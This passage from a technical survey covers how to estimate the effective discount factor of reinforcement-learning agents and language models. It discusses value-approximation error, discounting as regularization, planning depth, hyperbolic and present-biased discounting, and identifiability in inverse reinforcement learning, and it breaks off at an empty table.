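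The same correlation can mislead an agent with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates Q directly, again with a gamma of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. This required starting it in a cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

Cooperation here isn't good evidence that an agent would be patient elsewhere. The REINFORCE policies had only one parameter, which set the probability of defecting, so they couldn't represent a general concern for later rewards. A larger network might learn something more general, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

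Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefited from each cooperative choice. Cooperation fell to nearly the level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20 percent with ten learners and one-step intervals. The fix didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training led to faster and larger changes in users' interests.

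A developer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the best long-term results is also selecting over a longer period than gamma implies. This selection is probably weaker than in population-based training, which selects repeatedly and copies parameters during training. Still, a record of the agent's training should include how the developer chose between runs and the period over which they measured success.

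### Language models

Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens, and reinforcement learning usually treats each token as an action. An episode might be one answer to a math problem, with a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes a gamma of 1 as common practice for language models, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports the same for models that act over many steps and are rewarded only at the end. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), developers choose 1 so that training doesn't penalize long answers.

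The nominal weights are therefore 1 for every reward within the episode and 0 for everything after it. No single discount factor below 1 produces these weights. Even with them, pretraining or selection between models could produce a model that acts to affect what happens after the episode.

Other settings can favour short answers even when gamma is 1. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) uses a gamma of 1 and a lambda of 0.95, so if the critic has learned nothing, a token 100 places before the reward gets less than 1 percent of the credit. *TPPO* (2026) sets both to 1 in its main experiments. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* also penalizes each token for departing from the original model's behaviour. These penalties add up over a long answer, so they can discourage long reasoning much as discounting does.

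Some developers discount on purpose. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply a gamma below 1 to the reward for a correct answer, counting only the tokens used for reasoning. For a policy that succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it does, the discounted return is approximately

p × [1 - (1 - gamma)(L - 1)]

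If gamma is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one that takes the fewest steps among those with the highest chance of success. On several mathematics benchmarks, models trained with discounting gave substantially shorter answers with about the same accuracy.

Small changes in gamma matter here because answers are long. At a gamma of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 1,000 reasoning tokens and 0.61 after 5,000, so the longer attempt is better only if it is more than about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If a model values only correct answers and consistently uses 5,000 tokens for a 90 percent chance of success when 1,000 would give it 70 percent, its effective gamma is above about 0.99994.

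*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering the discount factor for the correctness reward made a model switch approaches more often, quickly abandoning those that didn't seem to lead directly to an answer. The same experiments used different discount factors for different rewards, with a low one for the repetition penalty, so a setup like this has no single nominal discount factor.

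### What researchers have measured in language models

There seems to be no published study that estimates a language model's discount factor from its trajectories and compares it with the gamma used to train it. Researchers have instead asked models to choose between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered $1,000 now or a larger amount after a delay, and found the amount at which each model switched to the later payment. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, fitted larger models' choices better than a constant gamma did. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models similar questions on behalf of a user and converted the answers into annual interest rates.

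Results differ across studies. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several trained to reason at length, didn't respond to delays and rewards as discounting predicts.

Even a consistent answer might have little to do with the training horizon, because the choices involve dollars over months rather than rewards over tokens, and a model may repeat how people in its training data choose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which the model's explanation is that it based its answer on common human decision-making. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reasons, but this one is plausible. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends such forced choices because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. That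 makes them useful for studying stated preferences, but an agent's horizon in a real task also depends on how well it plans.

The closest work to a behavioural estimate is probably *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). Its choice model includes both a discount factor and a probability that the agent looks only one step ahead, so occasional short-sighted decisions needn't lower the estimated discount factor. A more direct test would be to train copies of a language model with different nominal discount factors, then have each copy choose between a small reward after a few steps and a larger one after many. If the copies switched to the larger reward at different delays, in the order of their nominal discount factors, those factors would at least be affecting their choices.

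## How errors in learned values distort the estimate

An agent compares actions using learned values, which never exactly match the true values under the nominal discount factor (the one set in its configuration file). The difference is called the value-approximation error. If this error reduces the weight of distant rewards more than that of near ones, the agent acts as if its discount factor were lower than the nominal one. This can happen even if the developer has logged every reward and every random termination.

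### Errors build up with delay

In Q-learning and similar algorithms, each update towards r + gamma V(s'), called a backup, moves value back by only one transition, as *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) notes. The estimate ten steps before a reward therefore depends on the estimate nine steps before it, and so on. Each backup passes on the errors from later states and can add new ones.

Here is a constructed example. At the fork with a reward of 1 now or 2 after ten steps, an agent with a nominal gamma of 0.99 should value walking at 1.81 and walk. Suppose, though, that every backup loses 6 percent of the value it passes on. The agent then values walking at

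2 × (0.99 × 0.94)^10 = 2 × 0.931^10 = 0.97

so it takes the 1. It behaves exactly like an accurate agent with a gamma of 0.931, and its effective horizon appears to be about 14 steps instead of 100. Raising the nominal gamma would hardly help. Even at a gamma of 1, a 6 percent loss gives an apparent horizon of only 17 steps.

In one sense 0.931 is correct, because the effective discount factor describes how the agent behaves. But this estimate does not show that training favoured early rewards or that the agent will stay this impatient. Further training might remove the error, and the agent would then start to walk.

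If each backup loses a fixed amount instead of a percentage, the error acts like a penalty on every step. A loss of about 0.085 per backup is enough to make this agent take the reward of 1. If the errors stay the same size, doubling both rewards can separate the two cases, because an agent with the fixed loss would then walk and an agent with the percentage loss still wouldn't.

Stopping training early also leaves the learned values of distant rewards too low. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each sweep through the states moves every estimate 10 percent of the way to its target. The agent values walking at 0.75 after 100 sweeps and at 1.62 after 150. Before the 11th sweep, no value from the distant reward has reached the fork, so the agent takes the reward of 1 even if the distant reward is 2,000, which looks like a short planning depth rather than a low discount factor.

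Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured how errors build up in a simulated combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), one that passed value back a single step at a time and one that passed it back 64 steps at a time. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

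A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent's long-range values are accurate. The experiment measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show that the errors make an agent act as if it had a lower gamma.

Longer backups leave fewer places for errors to enter. If the agent in the constructed example passed value back ten steps at once and lost 6 percent only once, it would value walking at 1.70 and walk. But longer backups include whatever actions are in the training data, and *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* shows that each suboptimal action inside a backup adds bias. *Transitive RL* (2025) describes a related problem with learning from measured returns, which become noisier as they cover more steps.

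### Random errors and overestimation

Random errors affect the estimate differently. Suppose each backup adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over ten steps, these combine into an error in the value of walking with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The true gap in value between the options is 0.81, so fewer than 1 percent of agents trained this way would choose wrongly. If the immediate reward were 1.7 instead of 1, the gap would be only 0.11, and about 36 percent would choose wrongly.

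Once training stops, the errors are fixed, so an agent makes the same choice at the same fork every time. Across many similar forks, though, the choices look random, and an estimator that assumes a soft-optimal policy would fit them with a temperature of about 0.17. Its estimate of gamma could still be about right, because these errors, unlike the 6 percent loss, don't change the indifference point.

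Random errors that grow with delay can also bias the estimate of gamma. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to a goal. With a gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a route that is one step shorter is worth 0.009 more when the goal is 10 steps away, 0.004 more at 100 steps, and 0.00007 more at 500 steps. An agent with small errors in its learned values may therefore head straight for nearby goals but wander when the goal is far away.

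If errors also accumulate independently along each route, the agent's preference for the shorter route fades faster than discounting alone would cause. An observer who assumes a constant temperature and compares the preferences at 10 and 100 steps would infer a gamma of about 0.981, or a horizon of 54 steps instead of 100.

Overestimation can make the horizon look longer. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among the available actions, which is often too high. Suppose an agent with a gamma of 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or walk ten steps to a reward of 2. It should value walking at 0.70 and take the 1. But if every state on the walk offers two equally good actions, and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. Over ten steps this adds 0.33 after discounting, so the agent values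 walking at 1.03 and walks. An observer would wrongly conclude that its gamma is above 0.933.

A common remedy is double DQN, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. It uses one copy of the network to choose the best action and another to estimate that action's value, which typically reduces overestimation. Zhou and colleagues use an algorithm that overestimates for a different reason. It gives extra weight to transitions that turned out well, so when outcomes depend partly on chance, it partly attributes good luck to the agent's actions. The agent might then accept long gambles that an agent with accurate values and the same gamma would refuse.

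### Why developers lower gamma on purpose

Because long-range values are prone to error, developers often use a lower discount factor than the one they care about. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied this for an agent that estimates its environment's transition probabilities from data and then plans with them.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" explains that planning with a lower gamma can help by reducing overfitting. For known rewards, it counts the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At a gamma of 0 there is only one such policy, assuming no ties. The number never falls as gamma rises, and when gamma is close enough to 1, almost every policy is counted. A planner with little data and a long horizon can therefore choose a policy that looks good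 only because of errors in its model.

Their bound on the resulting loss involves the same trade-off between horizon and data that Xu and colleagues later used for inverse reinforcement learning.

To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and scored every policy at a gamma of 0.99. They gave the planner 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps each. The best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of under 3 steps, and rose with the amount of data. That average probably exaggerates the effect, because several discount factors often gave equally good policies and the researchers broke ties at random, which pulls the average away from 0.99. But planning at 0.99 led to clearly larger losses when data were scarce.

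Planning depth involves a similar trade-off. Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner that had a correct model of its environment but could simulate only a limited number of trajectories before each move. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. *HaM-World* (2026) found that a planner with a learned model performed best when planning 6 to 14 steps ahead on four control tasks. Planning 20 steps ahead reduced performance on three of them, by 9 to 86 percent. In *POMRL* (2022), the best discount factor rose when the planner had more data or a better initial model.

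Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for agents that learn values directly. Lowering gamma has the same effect as keeping it high and penalizing large values, a form of regularization. If the developer wants gamma but trains with a lower gamma', the equivalent penalty on each visited state is

w V(s)^2, where w = (gamma - gamma')/(2 gamma')

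The two versions produce the same sequence of estimates if the penalized one also multiplies rewards by gamma/gamma' and the learning rate by gamma'/gamma. The proof covers several algorithms that learn the value of a given policy by one-step or multi-step backups.

The formula also works in reverse. With the penalty in place, a learned value stops changing when

(1 + 2w) V(s) = r + gamma V(s')

so the agent discounts by gamma/(1 + 2w). (The rewards shrink by the same factor, but this affects both options equally.) A penalty with w of about 0.032 turns a gamma of 0.99 into 0.931, exactly as the 6 percent loss did. A developer could therefore produce the impatient agent from the constructed example without changing gamma at all.

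Many developers instead penalize the network's weights. Amit and colleagues show that this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor if the values are stored in a table and the data cover all states equally. If the data cover some states less than others, the same calculation implies that the penalty shrinks the values of those states more. The agent would then look more impatient in those states, and no single discount factor would describe its behavior.

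In small grid environments, Amit and colleagues found that lowering gamma made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce. Lowering gamma helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. They then trained simulated robots for up to 200,000 steps and scored them by undiscounted reward. A gamma of around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

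### Evidence from long tasks

Lowering gamma can also hurt, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they trained agents to control an evolutionary algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by mutating and recombining candidates. The algorithm had to find a hidden string of n bits, and the agent chose how many candidates to generate at each step. A good policy derived from theory takes about 67 steps for n = 50 and about 150 for n = 100, so the 100-step horizon at a gamma of 0.99 is long enough for the smaller problem but not the larger one.

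The table gives the expected runtime of the best policies for n = 300, divided by n, so lower is better. The theory-derived policy scores 6.3 and the optimal one 5.75.

| Nominal gamma | Double DQN, original reward | Double DQN, shifted reward | PPO, original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
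| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

With the original reward, double DQN did much better at the highest discount factors, although its learning remained fairly unstable. The shifted reward adds a negative constant at every step to encourage exploration, and a discount factor of 0.99 worked best with it. The discount factor made almost no difference for PPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties to the variance of the returns, which stayed roughly constant at a discount factor of 0.99 but grew exponentially with episode length at a discount factor of 1.

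In one study, runtimes alone didn't distinguish the PPO agent with a gamma of 0.9 from the one with a gamma of 1. The study didn't measure how accurate the learned values were, so it's only indirect evidence about value-approximation error.

Park and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which simulated robots learned from up to a billion recorded steps. Standard algorithms often stopped improving well before they solved the tasks. Passing value back several steps at once helped on many tasks. On others, it helped to split the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it. This suggests that accurate values may not be enough, because the network also has to learn which action leads towards a distant goal.

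Zhou and colleagues found that training robots to reach more distant goals can also make them worse at reaching nearby ones. They trained robots on goals at various distances, then tested them with a perfect planner that gave them only nearby subgoals. The drop in performance was large in robots that had learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning reduced it but didn't remove it. The researchers' explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about which action to take now, so the network learns to give goals less weight in general. An observer could easily mistake this weaker response to goals for impatience.

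### Telling error from preference

Allowing for nearly optimal policies, as in the case with known rewards, widens the range of possible discount factors but doesn't show whether errors have shifted the agent's behaviour in one direction. Three kinds of check could help detect such a shift.

An observer with access to the agent's network can compare its learned values with the returns it actually gets. This means starting the agent at different distances from a reward, recording what it collects, and discounting those rewards at the nominal gamma and at other candidates. For the agent with a nominal gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 2, the two kinds of loss would look like this:

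| Steps from the reward | Return at 0.99 | Learned value, 6% lost per backup | Gamma that matches it | Learned value, 0.085 lost per backup | Gamma that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 0.931 | 1.90 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.931 | 1.49 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.931 | 1.00 | 0.933 |

If the learned values fall further below the true discounted returns as the reward gets more distant, that suggests value-approximation error. The observer has to know the nominal gamma to tell, because an agent trained accurately at 0.931 would have the same values as one trained at 0.99 that loses 6 percent per step. If the learned values match the returns at 0.99 and the agent still takes the reward of 1, the cause is something else, such as a mismatch between actor and critic.

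The measured returns must include the bonuses and terminations used in training. Long delays may require many runs because returns vary so much. Q-learning estimates the return of the best policy, so if the agent acts badly later on, its measured return can fall below an accurate learned value.

An observer without access to the network can vary the delay while keeping the task equally difficult. For example, the environment could carry the agent to the distant reward once it has chosen to go, so that a longer delay requires no extra skill. The observer then repeats the test with the agent finding its own way over the same number of steps. If the agent looks more patient when the environment carries it, some of its apparent impatience in the second test came from the difficulty of finding the way. The perfect planner in the study by Zhou and colleagues is a good model for this check, because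 it separates an agent's competence from the distance to its goal. The check can't detect a uniform 6 percent loss, because that affects both versions equally.

The most direct approach would be to calibrate the estimator with reference agents, which an observer could do as follows:

1. Train several agents at each of a range of known discount factors, with the same algorithm, rewards, network size and amount of training as the agent in question.
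2. Run the estimator on their trajectories.
3. Plot the estimates against the nominal discount factors, including the spread between agents with the same gamma.
4. Find which nominal discount factors produce estimates like the one for the agent in question.

If every backup lost 6 percent, a perfect estimator would return these values:

| Nominal gamma | Estimated gamma | Estimated horizon (steps) |
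|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.846 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.931 | 14.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.939 | 16.4 |

An estimate of 0.931 would then be normal for an agent with a nominal gamma of 0.99. But the calibration would also show that the estimator can barely distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and differences between training runs could easily hide the small gap between their estimates. Comparing an agent with reference agents could be useful even to a developer who knows its nominal gamma. If the agent looks much more patient than reference agents with the same gamma, something other than the usual training errors is probably responsible.

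Training enough reference agents could take a lot of compute. The method in Amad and van der Schaar (2026), *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, might reduce the number needed. It uses a few networks trained at different settings of one continuous hyperparameter to learn to predict how a network would behave at the settings in between. In a simulated cancer treatment task, they trained PPO agents at three settings of a reward weight and predicted the behaviour at eight others. The predicted policies earned an average reward of 102, compared with 41 for the best existing method tested. Fitting the predictor took about 15 minutes, while training each new agent took about 3.5 hours.

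If the hyperparameter were gamma, the observer could work out how likely the agent's actions are at each discount factor and choose the one that fits best. The observer could also use the predictions to find the forks where agents with different gammas behave most differently, and test those.

Amad and van der Schaar tested their method on reward weights, forecasting quantiles and dropout, not discount factors. Gamma may be harder because the method assumes that behaviour changes fairly smoothly between settings, while an optimal policy changes abruptly at an indifference point. The observer would also need to train several agents at each gamma to separate its effect from chance differences between runs, and some at intermediate values to check the predictions.

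## Agents that fit no single discount factor

Nearly every method so far assumes exponential discounting, where each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same gamma. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this assumption to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from the conditions that an agent prefers earlier rewards to equal later ones and that its preferences depend on relative delays, not on calendar dates. Real agents can violate the second condition, and their choices can then be inconsistent with every gamma. This seems to be common in people. Abbring and Daljord cite a review which found that data often reject exponential discounting in favour of extra weight on the present.

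### Comparing choices at different delays

Suppose the observer knows how much the agent values each reward, and the agent chooses between a reward worth 1 now and a reward worth R after k steps. Choosing the later reward implies that gamma is above R^(-1/k), and choosing the immediate one implies that gamma is below it. Repeating the offer at several delays gives several bounds. If the highest lower bound is above the lowest upper bound, no single gamma fits all the agent's choices.

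An agent with hyperbolic discounting fails this test. For example, an agent that weights a reward k steps away by 1/(1 + 0.1k) prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.9 after 10 steps, because it would need at least 2. That choice requires a gamma of at most 0.938. The same agent prefers 5.5 after 40 steps to 1 now, because it needs only 5, and that choice requires a gamma of at least 0.958. No single gamma satisfies both bounds, so these two choices are enough to reject exponential discounting.

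If the observer finds the exact reward at which the agent switches, each delay gives its own estimate:

| Delay (steps) | Weight on the reward | Gamma with the same weight | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.961 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.976 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.995 | 217 |

The contradiction is much larger for an agent that doesn't discount but plans only 15 steps ahead. It chooses a reward of 1.01 after 15 steps over a reward of 1 now, which implies a gamma above 0.999. It also chooses 1 now over 1,000 after 16 steps, which implies a gamma below 0.65.

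How the estimated discount factor changes with delay can suggest why no single value fits. The estimates rise with delay for the hyperbolic agent and drop sharply at the cutoff for the agent with a fixed planning depth. Errors in learned values can also make the estimates inconsistent. For example, if an agent loses a fixed amount of value per backup, the estimates fall slowly with delay.

An implied gamma that rises with delay doesn't prove that any one agent discounts hyperbolically. Averaging the discount weights of two exponential agents, with gammas of 0.9 and 0.99, gives an implied gamma of 0.954 at a delay of 10 and 0.974 at a delay of 40. An observer should therefore test each agent separately.

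The test needs at least three delays if the delayed reward is of a different kind from the immediate one and the observer doesn't know how much a unit of it is worth to the agent. For an exponential agent, the logarithm of the switching reward then rises in a straight line with delay, but its intercept is unknown, and two points always lie on some line. At delays of 10, 40 and 100, the hyperbolic agent switches at rewards proportional to 2, 5 and 11. The first two points imply a gamma of 0.970 and the last two imply 0.987, so this agent still fails the test.

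### Planning depth as an alternative model

Exponential discounting with a positive gamma cannot reproduce a fixed planning depth. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give a one-line proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. A planner that stops after h steps gives no weight to later rewards, while exponential discounting weights the reward at step k by gamma^k times a positive constant, which is never zero.

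They then fitted a model with several depths to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model has one reward function for each person, and four policies, each trained on the sum of that reward over a different number of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy based on the current state.

The table shows how often each model's likeliest action matched what the person did, in episodes that the researchers had held back from training:

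| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no depth limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that varies by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the mix vary by state helped, even compared with a model of the same size that kept it fixed. But no model in the comparison let the discount factor vary by state instead, so the results don't show that depth is the better explanation. The model's "depth" is also not a strict cutoff, because each policy has a critic that estimates the value of everything after its h steps. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfect critic, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth, so the inferred depth partly reflects how accurate the critics are.

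If planning depth depends on the state, choices at the same delay could also contradict each other. In the road-crossing task, the fitted model relied more on its shallow policies near a vehicle and more on its deep ones on the highway. Offering the choices in otherwise identical situations would keep an effect of state from being mistaken for an effect of delay.

### Present bias and plans that reverse

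Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate rewards. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, illustrate it with an example from the economist Richard Thaler. People who prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. An exponential agent with daily discount factor gamma can't have both preferences, because in both choices it prefers two apples only if 2 gamma is more than 1.

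The simplest model of present bias is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson introduced as an approximation to hyperbolic discounting, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). It gives rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on the weights

1, b gamma, b gamma^2, b gamma^3, ...

where b is the present-bias factor, between 0 and 1, and gamma is now the long-run discount factor. (Economists usually write beta and delta.) With b = 0.4 and a daily gamma of 0.99, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.79 of an apple today. A year from now, b applies to both options and cancels, so two apples a day later are worth 1.98 times as much as one. This isn't the only possible explanation. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that discounting which varies randomly can produce the same reversals.

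Such preferences can make an agent abandon its own plan partway through a trajectory. Suppose the hyperbolic agent is walking down a corridor with a reward of 1 at step 20 and a reward of 1.8 at step 30, and can take only one of them. At the start, it values the rewards at 0.33 and 0.45, so it plans to walk past the first. Two steps before the first reward, it values them at 0.83 and 0.82, so it takes the first instead. An exponential agent that knows the corridor would never switch, because its choice depends only on whether 1.8 gamma^10 is more than 1, which doesn't change as it walks.

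An undiscounted agent with a planning depth of 15 can reverse its preference in the other direction. If the rewards are at steps 5 and 20, it initially sees only the smaller one and plans to take it. When it reaches step 5, the larger reward is 15 steps away and within its planning depth, so it passes up the smaller one and continues to the larger. The direction in which an agent's plans change could therefore help distinguish these two models. The observer would have to see the plan as well as the final choice, for example by having the agent commit to a reward at different points in the corridor.

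### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

What a present-biased agent does also depends on whether it expects its preferences to change. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent makes the best plan from the starting state and sticks to it.
- A naive agent makes the best plan from its current state at every step, wrongly assuming that it will follow through.
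- A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that.

In their gym example, the agent can go home for a reward of 0 or buy a membership for a reward of -1. If it buys the membership, it can still go home for 0, or it can exercise for a reward of -16 and then receive a reward of 30 from the benefits. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

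At the start, buying and exercising is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home looks better. The resolute agent buys and exercises. The naive agent buys and goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it goes home without buying.

An observer who knows the rewards and assumes exponential discounting would reach a different conclusion about each agent:

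| Agent | What it does | Discount factors that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises | Above 0.590 |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | None |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Below 0.590 |

Buying a membership and not using it loses 1 at every discount factor, so none fits the naive agent's behavior. The other two agents look like exponential discounters, although all three discount in the same way. Passing the test in one environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent discounts exponentially.

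A sophisticated agent is easier to detect if it can restrict its own future choices. Suppose it can pay 0.5 extra for a membership that doesn't let it go home before exercising. From the start, this membership is worth 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent pays. An exponential agent would refuse, because it would exercise without the restriction if exercising were worthwhile, though an agent that expects to make random mistakes might also pay. Abbring and colleagues suggest that this willingness to restrict future choices may be a more promising way to identify present bias than the methods economists use now. They knew of no one who had used it formally in this kind of model.

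### What such behaviour reveals about rewards

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can learn about these agents' rewards. They work mostly with environments that always end after a limited number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so a steady reward that never ended would have infinite value. All three kinds of policy exist in these environments. A resolute policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state, since the agent keeps discounting from the start of the episode.

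A result from the 1950s shows that exponential discounting is the only kind for which an agent's preferences never change as time passes. Under exponential discounting, all three definitions describe the ordinary optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards fit soft-optimal versions of the naive and sophisticated agents. Each kind of agent has its own Q-function, and two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if their Q-values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. This leaves one free number per state, as for exponential agents, but there is no simple formula for the rewards that fit, so the observer has to work them out backwards from the end of the episode. They leave an exact description for resolute agents to future work.

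Their other main results concern using the inferred reward with a different discount function. If the agent's discount function and the new one give different weights to a reward one step away, then every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the agent but different behaviour under the new function. This holds in any environment that always ends and where the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. If the two functions differ only at longer delays, it still holds in some environments. Both results cover all three kinds of agent.

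The cause is the same as in the three-state example with a slightly wrong gamma, but here the rewards needn't be huge. Suppose the hyperbolic agent with weights of 1/(1 + 0.1k) prefers a reward of 1 now to a route with one reward now and another at the next step. To the agent, the route is worth 0.955 whether the rewards along it are 0 and 1.05 or 1 and -0.05. But a planner with a gamma of 0.99 should take the route in the first case, where it is worth 1.04, and refuse it in the second, where it is worth 0.95. An observer who wants to help an impatient person act on their long-term interests can't tell from this behaviour which rewards the route has.

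These theorems assume that the observer knows the discount function. Abbring and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't. They prove that if one action has a known reward of zero, every combination of b and gamma has exactly one set of rewards that fits the agent's choices. This includes combinations with b = 1, which is exponential discounting, so data can reject exponential discounting only if the observer makes a further assumption about the rewards. For example, the choices in Thaler's apple example also fit an exponential agent that values apples differently on different days.

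### Learning a discount function from when an agent switches

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, assume that the rewards and the environment's dynamics are known and estimate the discount function. They work in continuous time and use the following form, in which a and c are the unknowns:

weight at time t = 1/(1 + t/c)^a

With a = 1 and c = 10, this is the hyperbolic curve from the first example. It describes an agent that has no preference for the present but knows that its task could end at any moment, and is unsure how high that risk is. The agent lowers its estimate of the risk the longer the task lasts, so that its expected termination rate at time t is a/(c + t). With a = 3 and c = 1, the rate falls from 3 at the start to 1 after two units of time. A reinforcement learning agent's estimate could fall in the same way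 if its episodes end at random and it has to learn the termination rate during each one.

The method uses the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. Just before a switch the old action is better, and just after it the new one is, so at the switch their Q-values must be equal. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick trial values for a and c.
2. Train a neural network to approximate the optimal values for that discount function.
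3. At each observed switch, calculate the difference between the Q-values of the two actions, and add up the squares of these differences.
4. Train a second network to estimate how the values depend on a and c, and use it to adjust them so that the sum gets smaller.

In one simulation, an agent chooses between spending its income and investing it at a varying interest rate. It spends at first, when the risk of losing its future rewards seems high, and later switches to investing. In another, an agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large one further away on the other. It collects the small reward first and later sets off for the large one. Neither policy would change over time with exponential discounting.

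Schultheis and colleagues added noise to the simulated switching times and calculated the sum of squares for a grid of values of a and c. The sum was low near the true values in both tasks, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them. This suggests the method can work, but they don't report how accurate the final estimates are, and they haven't tested it on people or trained agents. Early switches probably can't separate a from c, since the risk at the start depends only on a/c.

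Their agent becomes more patient over time but never abandons its plan, because it would have planned the switch from the start. Skalse and Abate call such an agent resolute. A naive agent restarts its discounting at every step, so the passage of time alone doesn't change its behaviour. Users of this method therefore need to know which kind of agent they are observing. They also need exact switching times, which are harder to get if the agent acts in discrete steps.

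### Estimating present bias and long-run discounting together

When rewards are partly unknown, economists estimate b and gamma with assumptions like those that identify a single discount factor. Abbring and colleagues assume that the agent is sophisticated and use two exclusion restrictions, at dates t1 and t2. With T dates in total, at most (T - t1)(T - t2) pairs of b and gamma fit the data, apart from some special cases. At least three dates are necessary, because a choice about the next step reveals only the product b × gamma.

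Even with enough dates, they find that data usually measure the product precisely but its two factors poorly. In the lobby with a coloured light, for example, suppose the environment carries the agent to the room with the chest after a set number of steps, and the agent has b = 0.7 and gamma = 0.95. The difference in log odds between the two colours is b × gamma^k × 1.434, which is 0.954 for a delay of one step and 0.906 for two. Dividing the second by the first gives gamma. But if the observer measures the second difference 0.05 too high, as 0.956, the estimate of gamma rises from 0.95 to 1.00. Comparing delays of one and ten steps is much more reliable, because the same error would raise the estimate only to 0.958.

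Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses changes in choices over time instead, again with some restrictions on the rewards. Liu and Lin, whose own method also relies on such changes, adapted Tsubota's estimator and compared it with two that assume exponential discounting. They simulated agents with a long-run gamma of 0.80, either without present bias or with b = 0.70. These are the results from a million simulated sequences:

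| | Exponential maximum likelihood | Adapted Tsubota estimator |
|---|---|---|
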